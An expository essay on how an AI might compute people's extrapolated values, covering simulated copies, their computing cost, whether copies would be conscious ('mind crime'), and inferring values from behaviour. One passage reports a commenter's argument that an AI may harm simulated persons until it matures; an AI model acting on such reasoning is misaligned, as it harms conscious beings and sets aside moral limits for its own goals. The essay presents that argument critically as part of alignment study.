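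Similarly, Yudkowsky feared that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby using only the baby's own wishes, the result might be a kind of super-infant instead of an adult. Babies' genes and parents direct them towards adulthood, but at six months their minds do not yet contain that aim.

A more modest reply is that the copy does not need to understand everything the AI understands. Patients can decide whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform it, if a surgeon explains the likely results. Similarly, the AI could do the technical reasoning and describe the outcomes in terms an ordinary Fred could weigh. The copy would remain recognisably Fred, but his verdict would depend heavily on how the AI described the outcomes.

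This would not work for outcomes that no description could make clear to a human. CEV limits the harm in such cases, since Yudkowsky wanted very distant versions of people to have more power to block actions than to demand them. Railton's A+ raises the same worry about identity, because A+ also has unlimited powers of thought. Railton could stipulate that A+ is still a version of A, but a programmer who wanted to run A+ would have to find changes that kept him a version of A.

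### Whether running someone forward idealises them

Time to think does not by itself make anyone wiser. Fred's copy might brood over Steve for fifty years and end up hating him more. If many copies live together, the most persuasive may win arguments they deserve to lose, or a faction may frighten the rest into agreement. The verdict would then depend on what happened to occur in the simulated world. CEV is meant to find what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be, and simulating immortal people going about their lives does not do that.

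Isolating the copies would create other pressures. Someone who was kidnapped, shut in a room and told to spend the rest of their life on one moral question might be mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. An accurate simulation of that person would react the same way. The unlimited computer in Christiano's design would relieve the boredom, but someone who could use it to create any companion or pleasure might never get back to the question.

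The designers could try to improve the conditions, for instance by preventing the copies from coercing one another. Yudkowsky allowed for some selection of this kind, suggesting that people's extrapolated volition might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, so that the AI would not look for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But he also wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, so it could not remove all social influence.

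Someone would have to decide which influences count as persuasion and which as coercion, and people disagree about this. A religious community may regard raising children in its faith as education, while its critics regard it as pressure. Two reasonable sets of rules could lead the copies to different stable conclusions. Choosing between the rules would require some of the values the simulation was supposed to reveal.

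Another approach is to run copies under many different conditions and keep only the conclusions that nearly all of them reach. This would filter out accidents, such as one charismatic copy winning a debate, but not pressures that affect every run, such as the strain of living for centuries.

*Humans Consulting HCH* describes a scheme that could avoid such long lives. A person answers a question with help from a machine that perfectly imitates what she would answer. The imitated person has a similar machine, and so on without end. If each of these people worked for only an afternoon, together they could do centuries of reasoning without any of them working long enough to go mad. The essay calls this the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also a "pretty problematic" one. The scheme would miss any changes of mind that come only with long experience.

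The objection damages simulation as a way of computing CEV more than it damages CEV's definition, because a copy that became bitter or frightened would only give a wrong estimate of what Fred would want. But nobody can say how wrong the estimate is until someone defines the idealised process that the AI is meant to approximate.

### Why no simulation can be perfect

Even if the designers settled all these questions, their copy of Fred would not live exactly the life that Fred would have lived. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that nobody could simulate people perfectly, whatever their computing power, because of "quantum divergences". Quantum physics gives only probabilities for some events at the scale of atoms. Such an event might change when a nerve cell fires, or eventually the weather on a day when Fred would have met someone who changed his mind. Over the years, small differences like these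 could make the copy's life diverge from Fred's.

Yudkowsky allowed a possible exception for people who had become computer programs, running on hardware insulated from all measurement of the outside world. Even then, he thought no one could extrapolate humanity perfectly without running the process.

For this reason he wanted the AI to look for general features of the outcome that it could confidently predict. He thought it impossible to predict that you will walk into a barber's shop in Spokane in five years, but an AI might still be almost certain that you will object to being turned into paperclips. Where an event could go either way, the AI should work out both results and measure the spread.

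A computer simulation can hide this spread. If every run uses the same list of random numbers, the copy will always give the same verdict, even if others were possible. To measure the spread, the AI has to run more copies with different random numbers. If ten independent copies all agree, the AI can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of possible copies would disagree. To lower that figure to 1%, it would need about 300 copies, all in agreement.

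Running more copies would give a better measure of the spread but would not remove it. Yudkowsky accepted that too much spread would make CEV fail, even in an emergency.

### What the copies would cost

Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds. If a computer needs 10¹⁸ operations (basic arithmetic steps) to simulate one second of a brain's activity, simulating one copy for fifty years takes about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Simulating ten copies of each of the world's 8 billion people for that long would take about 1.3 × 10³⁸. Running the copies faster would shorten the wait but wouldn't change these totals.

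The figure of 10¹⁸ comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. It is their estimate for a network of simplified nerve cells that send one another pulses. They estimated about 10²² operations per second for a model of the electrical behaviour within each cell, 10²⁵ for one that includes the cells' metabolism, and 10⁴³ for a simulation of individual molecules.

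Joe Carlsmith gave lower estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), but they were for performing tasks as well as a human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A computer could match Fred's abilities without reaching his verdicts, so these estimates may be too low for a copy of him.

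| What the computer models | Operations per second | One copy for 50 years | Ten copies each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ |
| Simplified nerve cells (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within cells (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10⁴² |
| Cells' metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |

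*Superintelligence 8*, part of a discussion of a later book by Bostrom, equates 10⁸⁵ operations with 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life, close to the result for simplified nerve cells. The agreement is weak confirmation because Bostrom also helped produce the 2008 estimate.

For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest AI models of 2025. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, one copy of Fred would take about as many operations as three such training runs, and ten copies of everyone would take about as many as 250 billion runs. Even if training runs became a thousand times larger, ten copies of everyone would still take as many operations as 250 million of them.

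The AI could estimate how many people would agree with a proposition by copying only a random sample of them. If every copy's verdict were right and 80% of people would agree, a sample of about 2,700 people would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points with 99% confidence. Running ten copies of each person would take about 4 × 10³¹ operations, roughly as many as training Grok 4 85,000 times. But people in CEV are supposed to grow up together, so the AI would also have to simulate a society for the copies, perhaps by using models that need less compute for everyone outside the sample.

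These computing demands would matter much less to a very advanced AI. *Superintelligence 8* estimates that people could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations with the matter and energy they might reach by colonising space, and 10³⁸ is a negligible fraction of that. But CEV is meant to determine what the AI should do at the start, so the AI would have to build vast computers before it knew whether people wanted it to.

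### The state of brain emulation

Nobody has yet built a model of a person that could be copied. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of neuroscience laboratories, published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons. A human brain has around a million times that volume and about 86 billion neurons.

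Later that year, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. A general model like this would be of little use for extrapolating Fred, because the AI needs to know how he differs from Steve.

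Researchers have come closer with fruit flies. In 2024 they published a wiring map of one adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used such data to build a simulation that correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. The simulated neurons were very simple, and the connections between them never changed, so the model could react to sugar but not learn from it. A copy of Fred would have to learn, because the AI runs the copy forward to see how Fred would change his mind.

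## When a detailed simulation would itself be a person

A copy of Fred that could learn, argue and change his mind for fifty years might also be able to suffer. This gives a moral argument against simulated copies that would apply even if they predicted people perfectly. The argument is that a running model of a person is conscious if it is detailed enough, and that conscious beings have moral claims. An AI that computed CEV by simulation would create a vast number of these beings, use them to answer its questions and then switch them off. It would therefore do serious wrong before it had helped anyone.

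### Whether a copy would be conscious

An accurate copy of Fred must reproduce everything he says, including what he says about himself. If asked whether he is conscious, Fred says yes. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), a detailed enough model would also say yes, for much the same reason. Anyone who believes Fred but not the copy has to find a difference between them that plays no part in making Fred say he is conscious.

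The philosopher David Chalmers supported this conclusion with a thought experiment in 1995. Surgeons replace Fred's nerve cells one at a time with chips that send the same signals, and Fred keeps talking and acting exactly as before. If his experience faded during the replacement, he would be badly wrong about his own mind while still reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

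Some philosophers hold that no computation is enough for consciousness. John Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he thought that simulating a mind doesn't produce a mind either. His critics reply that some simulations do produce what they simulate. For example, a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and the critics think consciousness is more like addition than like rain.

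According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. The parts of an ordinary computer affect one another in much the same limited way whatever program it runs, so on this theory even a perfect simulation of Fred would have almost no consciousness. The same simulation might be conscious on hardware built like a brain. Other researchers tie consciousness to living bodies, which have to keep themselves alive.

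*The Interests of Digital Minds* acknowledges that there are no universally agreed criteria for when a system has experiences. In a 2020 survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected or leaned against it.

If Searle or Tononi is right, the simulation procedure becomes much easier to defend. Both deny that the copy would feel anything, but both can accept that it would answer as Fred does, so an AI could learn what Fred wants without harming anyone. The physicist Roger Penrose's view would not help, because he thinks that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. A copy might then lack Fred's judgement as well as his consciousness.

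A project would need to be nearly certain that simulated people are not conscious before relying on that view. Ten copies of each of 8 billion people would make 80 billion copies. If there were even a 10% chance that all of them were conscious, the expected number of conscious beings created would be 8 billion.

### What people would owe a conscious copy

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe two qualities commonly linked to moral status. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. Hurting a mouse without a strong justification is wrong because a mouse is sentient. A computer program with both sentience and the sapience of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a human being.

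Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on what it runs on or how it came to exist. If two beings have the same experiences and abilities, favouring the one made of carbon over the one made of silicon would be like favouring people for their skin colour. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. These principles apply only if the copy has experiences like Fred's, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky make clear that the principles don't establish that a computer could be conscious.

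Someone who thinks moral rules exist for mutual benefit might still deny that copies have claims, since a copy inside a computer can neither repay kindness nor retaliate, but this reasoning would also exclude newborn babies. Another objection is that a copy loses nothing by ending painlessly, because it would never have lived without the procedure, but parents could use the same reasoning to justify painlessly killing their child.

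### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to that part of the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to study their psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations. Bostrom thought that doing this to trillions of simulations might be morally equivalent to genocide. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, a 2025 book by Nathan Rourke uses the term more broadly, for any abuse or exploitation of digital minds.

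Much would depend on what a conscious simulation's life was like, so Bostrom did not claim that creating one is always wrong. A copy of Fred that lives for fifty years among friends has something like an ordinary life, and the main objection is that the AI ends that life once it has its answer. A copy that exists for ten seconds so that the AI can see how Fred takes bad news has no such life to compensate for the harm.

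There could be far more of these brief copies than there are people. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that an AI might consider many possible versions of each person. If it tested a thousand hypotheses about how each of 8 billion minds works, it would run 8 trillion models. Yudkowsky worried that such models might be people "who die when they are disproven".

Some people would accept this harm for the sake of a good future. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* considered an AI that commits mind crime only until it is mature enough to see that its own values forbid it. The commenter argued that the benefits would far outweigh the harm, and that fixing the problem would not justify even a slightly higher risk that someone else builds a dangerous AI first. Arbital agrees that mind crime would not destroy humanity's future, but warns that it could be far worse than all human tragedy to date.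 The commenter's argument also assumes that a safer procedure would cause a serious delay. If an AI could estimate people's extrapolated values nearly as quickly without conscious copies, there would be no excuse for creating them.

### Certifying that a model is not a person

In 2004, Yudkowsky pointed out that he could imagine people, at least approximately, without creating new people. This shows that some predictions don't require a simulated person. But people use imagination for fairly easy predictions, such as how a friend will react to a present. It would be a poor guide to what that friend would think after fifty years of study.

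By 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that simplifying a model would be enough to make it safe. Astronomers could not predict the planets' motions very accurately until their models tracked each planet's position from moment to moment, and the best predictions of a person might also require something close to a simulation. Programmers could replace some details with abstractions, but the abstract parts would still interact with the rest, and Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know the result was not sentient.

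He returned to the problem in 2013 while discussing how an improved version of a person might compare the lives open to that person. He wrote that the model of those lives "had better be abstract", or the AI might create people while deciding whether to create them. He also had no good idea how to build an evaluator that cares about conscious experiences without having any itself.

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test either certifies that the computation is not a person or leaves the question open. It must never clear a computation that is a person, but it may fail to clear any number of harmless ones. Designers could use several such tests, and the AI could run anything that at least one of them cleared. In principle, designers would need only enough understanding of consciousness to recognise some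 of the things that lack it, not a complete theory.

A test that cleared nothing would meet this standard, but a useful test has to clear models complex enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky had no such test to offer. Arbital explains why one would be hard to find. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain a person, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs one. If the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling people, the most accurate model left may be a conscious one that the test misses. The test also can't run a program to check whether it is conscious, because running it might create a person.

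Even a very low error rate might be too high. If all 8 trillion models in the earlier example were conscious and the test wrongly cleared one in a million, the AI would still create 8 million people.

### How a ban could bias the extrapolation

Yudkowsky feared that a ban on sentient simulations would introduce a bias, which could distort the AI's estimate of people's extrapolated wishes. Designers therefore might not be able to start with a rough test for sentience and rely on those wishes to correct it. He thought a ban might even keep the extrapolation from starting and leave moral questions unanswered, such as what makes a simulation "sentient". Arbital describes this as a problem of development order, because the AI would need the answer before it could safely look for it.

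An invented example shows how the bias could arise. Suppose an AI wants to know whether it may use M, a simplified kind of model that reacts to injury but forgets everything after a minute. It tries to predict what 100 people would decide after long reflection. Forty of them would decide that M is not sentient, because they accept a short argument that nothing without lasting memory can be sentient. The AI can predict this with a crude model that the test clears. The other 60 would decide that M is sentient, but only after imagining in detail what a minute of its existence might be like. To follow their reasoning, the AI would need models that represent the imagined pain so fully that the test would not clear them.

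If the AI leaves those 60 people out, it finds unanimous agreement that M is not sentient. If it uses their present opinions instead, and 45 of them currently think M is not sentient, it finds 85% agreement. The true figure is 40%. Either way, it might then use M trillions of times. If M predicted the 60 people correctly, the AI would discover its mistake, but only by running the models that most people would have wanted it to avoid.

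A more careful AI would report that between 0 and 60 of the 100 people would call M sentient, and leave the ban in place. Yudkowsky's rule against guessing requires this. The drawback is that the question might stay open indefinitely, as might other questions that people answer by imagining someone else's experience, such as how to treat animals.

Paul, apparently Christiano, commented on the Arbital article that he thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the difficulty. If an AI's goal were whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought, Paul argued, it would not have to simulate him to realise that he would object to the simulation. A basic understanding of his views would rule out the worst cases, and the AI could avoid doubtful ones or ask a human about them. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might need a very deep understanding of people to judge unfamiliar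 programs correctly, and might commit a great deal of mind crime while acquiring that understanding.

In the example of M, the commenter's approach would keep the AI from creating people by accident, because the AI would see that M was a doubtful case and avoid it. But with the ban in place, the AI still wouldn't know what the 60 people would decide.

### Keeping copies alive and asking for consent

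A project could also allow conscious copies and try to treat them well. Arbital suggests storing them rather than deleting them, and making sure they are happy or at least do not suffer. Storage takes few resources, but it leaves a copy unconscious, and somebody has to wake it eventually. Keeping every copy happy would also affect the results, since a copy of Fred that never grieved could not show how grief would change him.

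Keeping the copies running would take a lot of energy. If each of 80 billion copies needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, together they would need 8 × 10²⁸ operations per second for as long as they lived. Present AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so the copies would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 20,000 times the world's electricity output. Running them at a thousandth of normal speed, which they would not notice, would reduce this to a little over 20 times the world's output.

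Living copies would also have their own wishes about the future, which CEV would not count. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that CEV extrapolates only existing humans, so digital minds would matter only as far as those humans came to care about them. Moret proposes including all sentient beings. But if CEV gave each copy the same weight as an original, ten copies of everyone would together have ten times the weight of the originals, and whoever decided how many copies to make of each person could change the result.

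The AI could also ask Fred's permission before copying him. That would respect his control over his own mind and private memories, but the copy, not Fred, would live through the fifty years and face being switched off. The copy would remember agreeing, which gives the consent some weight. Still, a volunteer in a medical experiment may withdraw at any time. If copies had the same right, the AI would get its verdicts only from those who were content to stay.

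People who refused to be copied would be missing too, and many would probably refuse because they believed copies can suffer. Leaving them out would bias the extrapolation on that question, as a ban would. Babies could not consent, and the hunter-gatherer Fred could hardly understand the request.

To be sure of not wronging any copies, a project would have to use only models it knew were not conscious. Nobody can yet certify that a complex model of a human mind is not conscious, so the models would have to be much simpler, perhaps only a statistical summary of what a person values and which arguments tend to persuade them. Such models would probably predict individuals less accurately than a copy could, and the AI would have to treat what they missed as spread.

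## Estimating extrapolated values without running a copy

A much simpler model might be enough if an AI only needed to know what Fred believes and values. A direct approximation is a procedure that uses such a model to estimate a person's extrapolated values without running a simulated copy. Yudkowsky outlined one in 2013, which he called "construing a volition". In a construal, the AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions and then makes specified changes to it.

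### From a predicted choice to a corrected one

The AI first observes Fred and learns to predict what he will choose. Yudkowsky thought this was straightforward in principle, because a mathematical ideal called Solomonoff induction already describes how to learn from evidence with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But an accurate prediction of Fred's choice can be bad advice, because if he mistakes a glass of bleach for water, a good model will predict that he drinks it.

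The AI therefore divides the model into Fred's beliefs about the world and his terminal values, which are what he wants for its own sake. It replaces his beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and recomputes his choice.

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty makes these steps precise. Let U(o) be a number for how much Fred values an outcome o, and let P₁(o | a) be the probability that Fred gives to that outcome if he takes action a. The expected utility of the action, by Fred's own beliefs, is

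EU₁(a) = Σ P₁(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The theory assumes that Fred takes the action for which this total is highest. The AI keeps U and puts in its own probabilities, P₂:

EU₂(a) = Σ P₂(o | a) × U(o).

The AI's estimate of Fred's volition is the action with the highest EU₂. Finding U is the hard part, but once the AI knows U, it needs only a few multiplications to evaluate each action, compared with about 10²⁷ operations to simulate a copy of him for fifty years.

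### Fred and the glass of bleach

Suppose Fred picks up a glass of clear liquid. He values drinking water at 1, drinking bleach at −1000 and refusing the glass at 0, and he gives bleach a probability of 0.0001. For him, drinking is worth

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1000) ≈ 0.9.

This is more than 0, so he drinks. The AI saw someone fill the glass from a bleach bottle and puts the probability of bleach at 0.999. With Fred's values unchanged, drinking is worth

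0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (−1000) ≈ −999,

and the AI advises him to refuse.

The AI could be quite wrong about the numbers and still give the right advice. Given Fred's values, refusing is better whenever the chance of bleach is above 1 in 1,001. Given the AI's probability, refusing is better whenever Fred's value for bleach is below about −0.001, so even a slight dislike is enough.

But the AI can't learn from Fred's choice that he minds bleach. If he thinks the chance of bleach is 0.0001, he will drink as long as he values bleach at more than −9,999, including at any positive value. The AI doesn't know what he believes, either. Perhaps Fred knows what is in the glass and wants it. Suppose he values bleach at 1, values water and refusing at 0, and gives bleach a probability of 0.999. Drinking is then worth 0.999 to him, so he drinks. His belief already matches the AI's, so correcting it changes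 nothing and the AI advises him to drink.

Economists have long faced the same problem when they estimate people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economists' methods alongside those of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. For a person who faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, they count 321 unknowns in the model of her values and beliefs, but only 20 independent numbers in a complete record of how often she takes each action.

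The AI could get better evidence by telling Fred what is in the glass. If he puts it down, he presumably didn't want bleach. This inference depends on Fred acting sensibly on his beliefs.

### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what an AI could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit Fred if together they produce his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also suppose that the AI already knows what Fred would do in every situation, so more observation would not help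 it.

Under these conditions, every possible reward function fits Fred's behaviour, because the AI can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, some of which are about as simple as any explanation could be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation is that Fred wants nothing and merely follows a fixed rule. Another is that he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does, in which case drinking bleach was his goal. A third is that he hates everything he does and always chooses the worst action available.

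These explanations are short because each adds only a line or two to a description of Fred's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, since anyone can work out the behaviour from the planner and the reward function. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of Fred's actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, an irrelevant number that people have just seen can change how much they will pay for something, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of Fred would have to include the size of such effects in him.

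Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Another of their results doesn't depend on that conjecture. Any explanation of Fred can be changed by reversing all his values, so that he loves whatever he hated, and adding a planner that reverses them back before he acts. The new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish Fred from someone who wants the opposite of everything Fred wants and is very bad at getting it.

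An AI that can't tell these people apart may do a lot of damage. Suppose it must either leave Fred the glass or take it away, and the wrong choice leaves him 2 points worse off than the right one. If the AI tosses a coin, he is on average 1 point worse off than if it had chosen correctly, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result: whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

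### Assumptions that could settle the split

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think an AI would need some too.

One such assumption would let the AI look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he had them. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and trust that the odds favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to make the same bet. An AI that could follow her reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's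 behaviour. It would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, Bob and winning.

The most common assumption on Rawat and Rust's list of those economists use is that people's beliefs are accurate, which lets an economist treat the beliefs as known and solve for the values. This doesn't help with construal, which is meant to correct false beliefs. Economists can also assume that they know what someone wants and solve for the beliefs. One research team assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and then estimated what they believed about where to aim. This approach doesn't work for Fred's life as a whole, because nobody knows what would count as winning.

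Another option is to assume the value of one action in each situation, such as that doing nothing is always worth 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still get their values wrong. More promisingly, mathematicians have proved that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their reward function up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns values into actions. The reversed Fred behaves like the real one in every environment, so watching him in more environments would not help the observer tell them apart.

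Construal uses a model of Fred in the way most likely to expose such mistakes. Suppose he takes the left-hand road every morning because he believes it leads to a well. One model rewards him for reaching water, and another rewards him for walking on the left-hand road. Both predict his behaviour. If the AI discovers that the well is on the right, it can use the first model to redirect him, but with the second it would leave him on the wrong road.

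Rawat and Rust describe an extreme version of the faulty model, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits any behaviour perfectly, but it makes every situation equally valuable in the long run. New information about where an action leads therefore makes no difference, so the AI will always advise Fred to carry on as before.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves general results about this problem for the three most common models of how people choose. The ambiguity does no harm if the AI uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them, but it may do harm in a new one. An AI that corrects Fred's beliefs in effect moves his values into a new environment.

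Skalse and Abate also examined what happens when the AI has a slightly wrong model of how Fred chooses. Some errors have little effect on the values it infers, but even a mild error about how much he discounts the future, or about what his actions lead to, can make those values very wrong.

Discounting can have a large effect. Suppose Fred turns down an exercise course that would take 1 unit of effort today and improve his health in a year. If the AI assumes that each day's delay reduces a benefit by 0.1%, the benefit keeps 69% of its value over the year, so the AI infers from Fred's refusal that he values better health at less than 1.4 units. If each day's delay really reduces it by 1%, only 2.6% remains, and he might value better health at anything up to 39 units.

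Most models assume a constant daily rate like this, but people seem to discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) is the first paper to analyze how much an observer can learn about the rewards of people who discount in such ways. The AI would still have to decide whether Fred's impatience is a mistake to correct or part of what he wants.

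The AI may not need to know Fred's values exactly. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. The AI could limit its advice to cases where all the plausible accounts of Fred lead to the same advice, and treat every other case as spread. It would first need a normative assumption to exclude the reversed Fred, because otherwise the accounts would hardly ever agree.

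### Building values from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong proposed some normative assumptions of his own in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019). His method looks for values in the comparisons people make in their heads, as well as in what they do. When Fred wonders whether to go fishing, he might imagine a wet afternoon that ends with fish for dinner and a dry one that ends without, and decide he would rather have the fish. Armstrong called a judgement like this a partial preference, because it covers only the few things the person was thinking about and doesn't rank every possible future of the world. The normative assumption is that such judgements reveal what Fred values.

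Fred has never made most of the comparisons the AI would need. To fill the gaps, the AI asks him short hypothetical questions or predicts how he would answer them. Armstrong wanted the questions to be short because a long one could change a person's values. If Fred needs a week of argument to understand a question, he may finish the week with new opinions.

The AI then gives each partial preference a weight and combines them into a utility function. Suppose Fred is offered a job in the city. Higher pay has a weight of 3, outdoing Steve has a weight of 2, and living near his family has a weight of 4. Taking the job scores 5 and staying scores 4, so he should take it. But Fred also wishes he were less envious. Armstrong's method allows for preferences about preferences, which he called meta-preferences. If this meta-preference reduces the weight of outdoing Steve from 2 to 0.5, the job scores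 only 3.5 and Fred should stay.

This lets the AI estimate, with little computation, what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished to be. But the answer depends on how strongly a meta-preference counts. If Fred's wish reduced the weight only to 1.5, the job would still win by 4.5 to 4. Armstrong accepted that reasonable people could combine the same preferences in different ways, and he hoped for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one.

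His method also stays closer to the present Fred than CEV does. Short questions can show whether Fred wants to know where the diamond is, but they can't determine the hunter-gatherer Fred's views on AI design.

### What corrected beliefs leave out

Yudkowsky's formula has a similar limit, because it changes Fred's probabilities but not U. Suppose Fred still hates Steve and wants to kill him, and his only false belief is about where Steve lives. An AI that corrected only this belief would direct Fred to Steve's house.

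Yudkowsky's 2013 outline also allowed for reflection and self-modification, but these are much harder to write as a formula. After a year of reflection, Fred might care about different things, so the AI would need a rule for how his values change as well as a better set of facts.

Even learning facts can require such a rule. Suppose the hunter-gatherer Fred wants to keep the spirits of his ancestors content. The AI's account of the world contains no spirits, so P₂ gives no probability to anything this value is about. The AI could drop the value or interpret it as a wish to look after graves and keep old customs. Fred's choices so far fit both options, since he has never had to consider a world without spirits.

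An AI could try to model reflection statistically. Suppose that in each year of discussion, 30% of the people who hold view A move to view B, and 10% of those who hold B move back. In the long run the share who hold B settles at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%,

whatever their opinions at the start. The AI would have estimated the result of a very long debate without simulating anyone.

These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure real ones, and they are already testing how well language models predict individual people. Today, though, they can measure rates only for ordinary people over a few years. If B's supporters moved back at only 2% a year, the share of people holding B would settle at about 94%. The AI would also learn little about Fred himself from the calculation, because he would keep changing his mind, with a 75% chance of holding B in any given year. The AI should report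 this unpredictability as spread.

### Whether a utility function can represent a person's values

Yudkowsky's formula and Armstrong's method both represent the value of each outcome as a single number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that human values don't have this form. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

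In a standard example in philosophy, Fred cannot rank life as a musician against life as a doctor. If he valued them exactly equally, an extra £100 for the doctor would make him prefer that career, but it does not. No utility function can describe this, because it would give the two careers either unequal numbers, which would rank them, or equal numbers, in which case the extra £100 would make the doctor's number larger.

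One answer is to give Fred several utility functions, some of which favour music and some medicine. The AI then recommends an action only if all of them favour it. If Fred wants water, all of them would favour refusing the bleach, while the choice of career would stay open. This fits CEV's general rule about leaving options open, but the AI would give less guidance on difficult choices, where people would most want its help.

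Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose Fred refuses to lie to Steve. He may value honesty, or he may only be afraid that Steve will find out. His preference ranking is the same in both cases. But if the AI knows that Steve would never find out, it has to know Fred's reason to work out what Fred would want if he knew this too. Construal needs such reasons whenever it corrects a belief.

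Real people's choices may not fit any utility function. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite experiments in which people systematically break the consistency rules of expected utility theory. They think specifying CEV would be no easier than specifying human preferences directly. One source of inconsistency is that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Having £100 may therefore please Fred if he started with nothing and upset him if he started with £200. Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that a construal would have to turn such judgements into consistent values for outcomes.

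These inconsistencies are not necessarily errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational person does not have to maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. This would not require a complete account of Fred's values, but it would replace CEV's target with the negotiated standards.

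### Searching hard with an imperfect estimate

A good estimate of Fred's values may still lead to bad results if an AI searches hard enough for the outcome with the highest estimated value. In the bleach case, the AI compares only two actions, and an error of several hundred points in the value of bleach would not matter. A very powerful AI might choose among billions of possible futures, and the one with the highest estimated value is likely to be one that the AI overrates.

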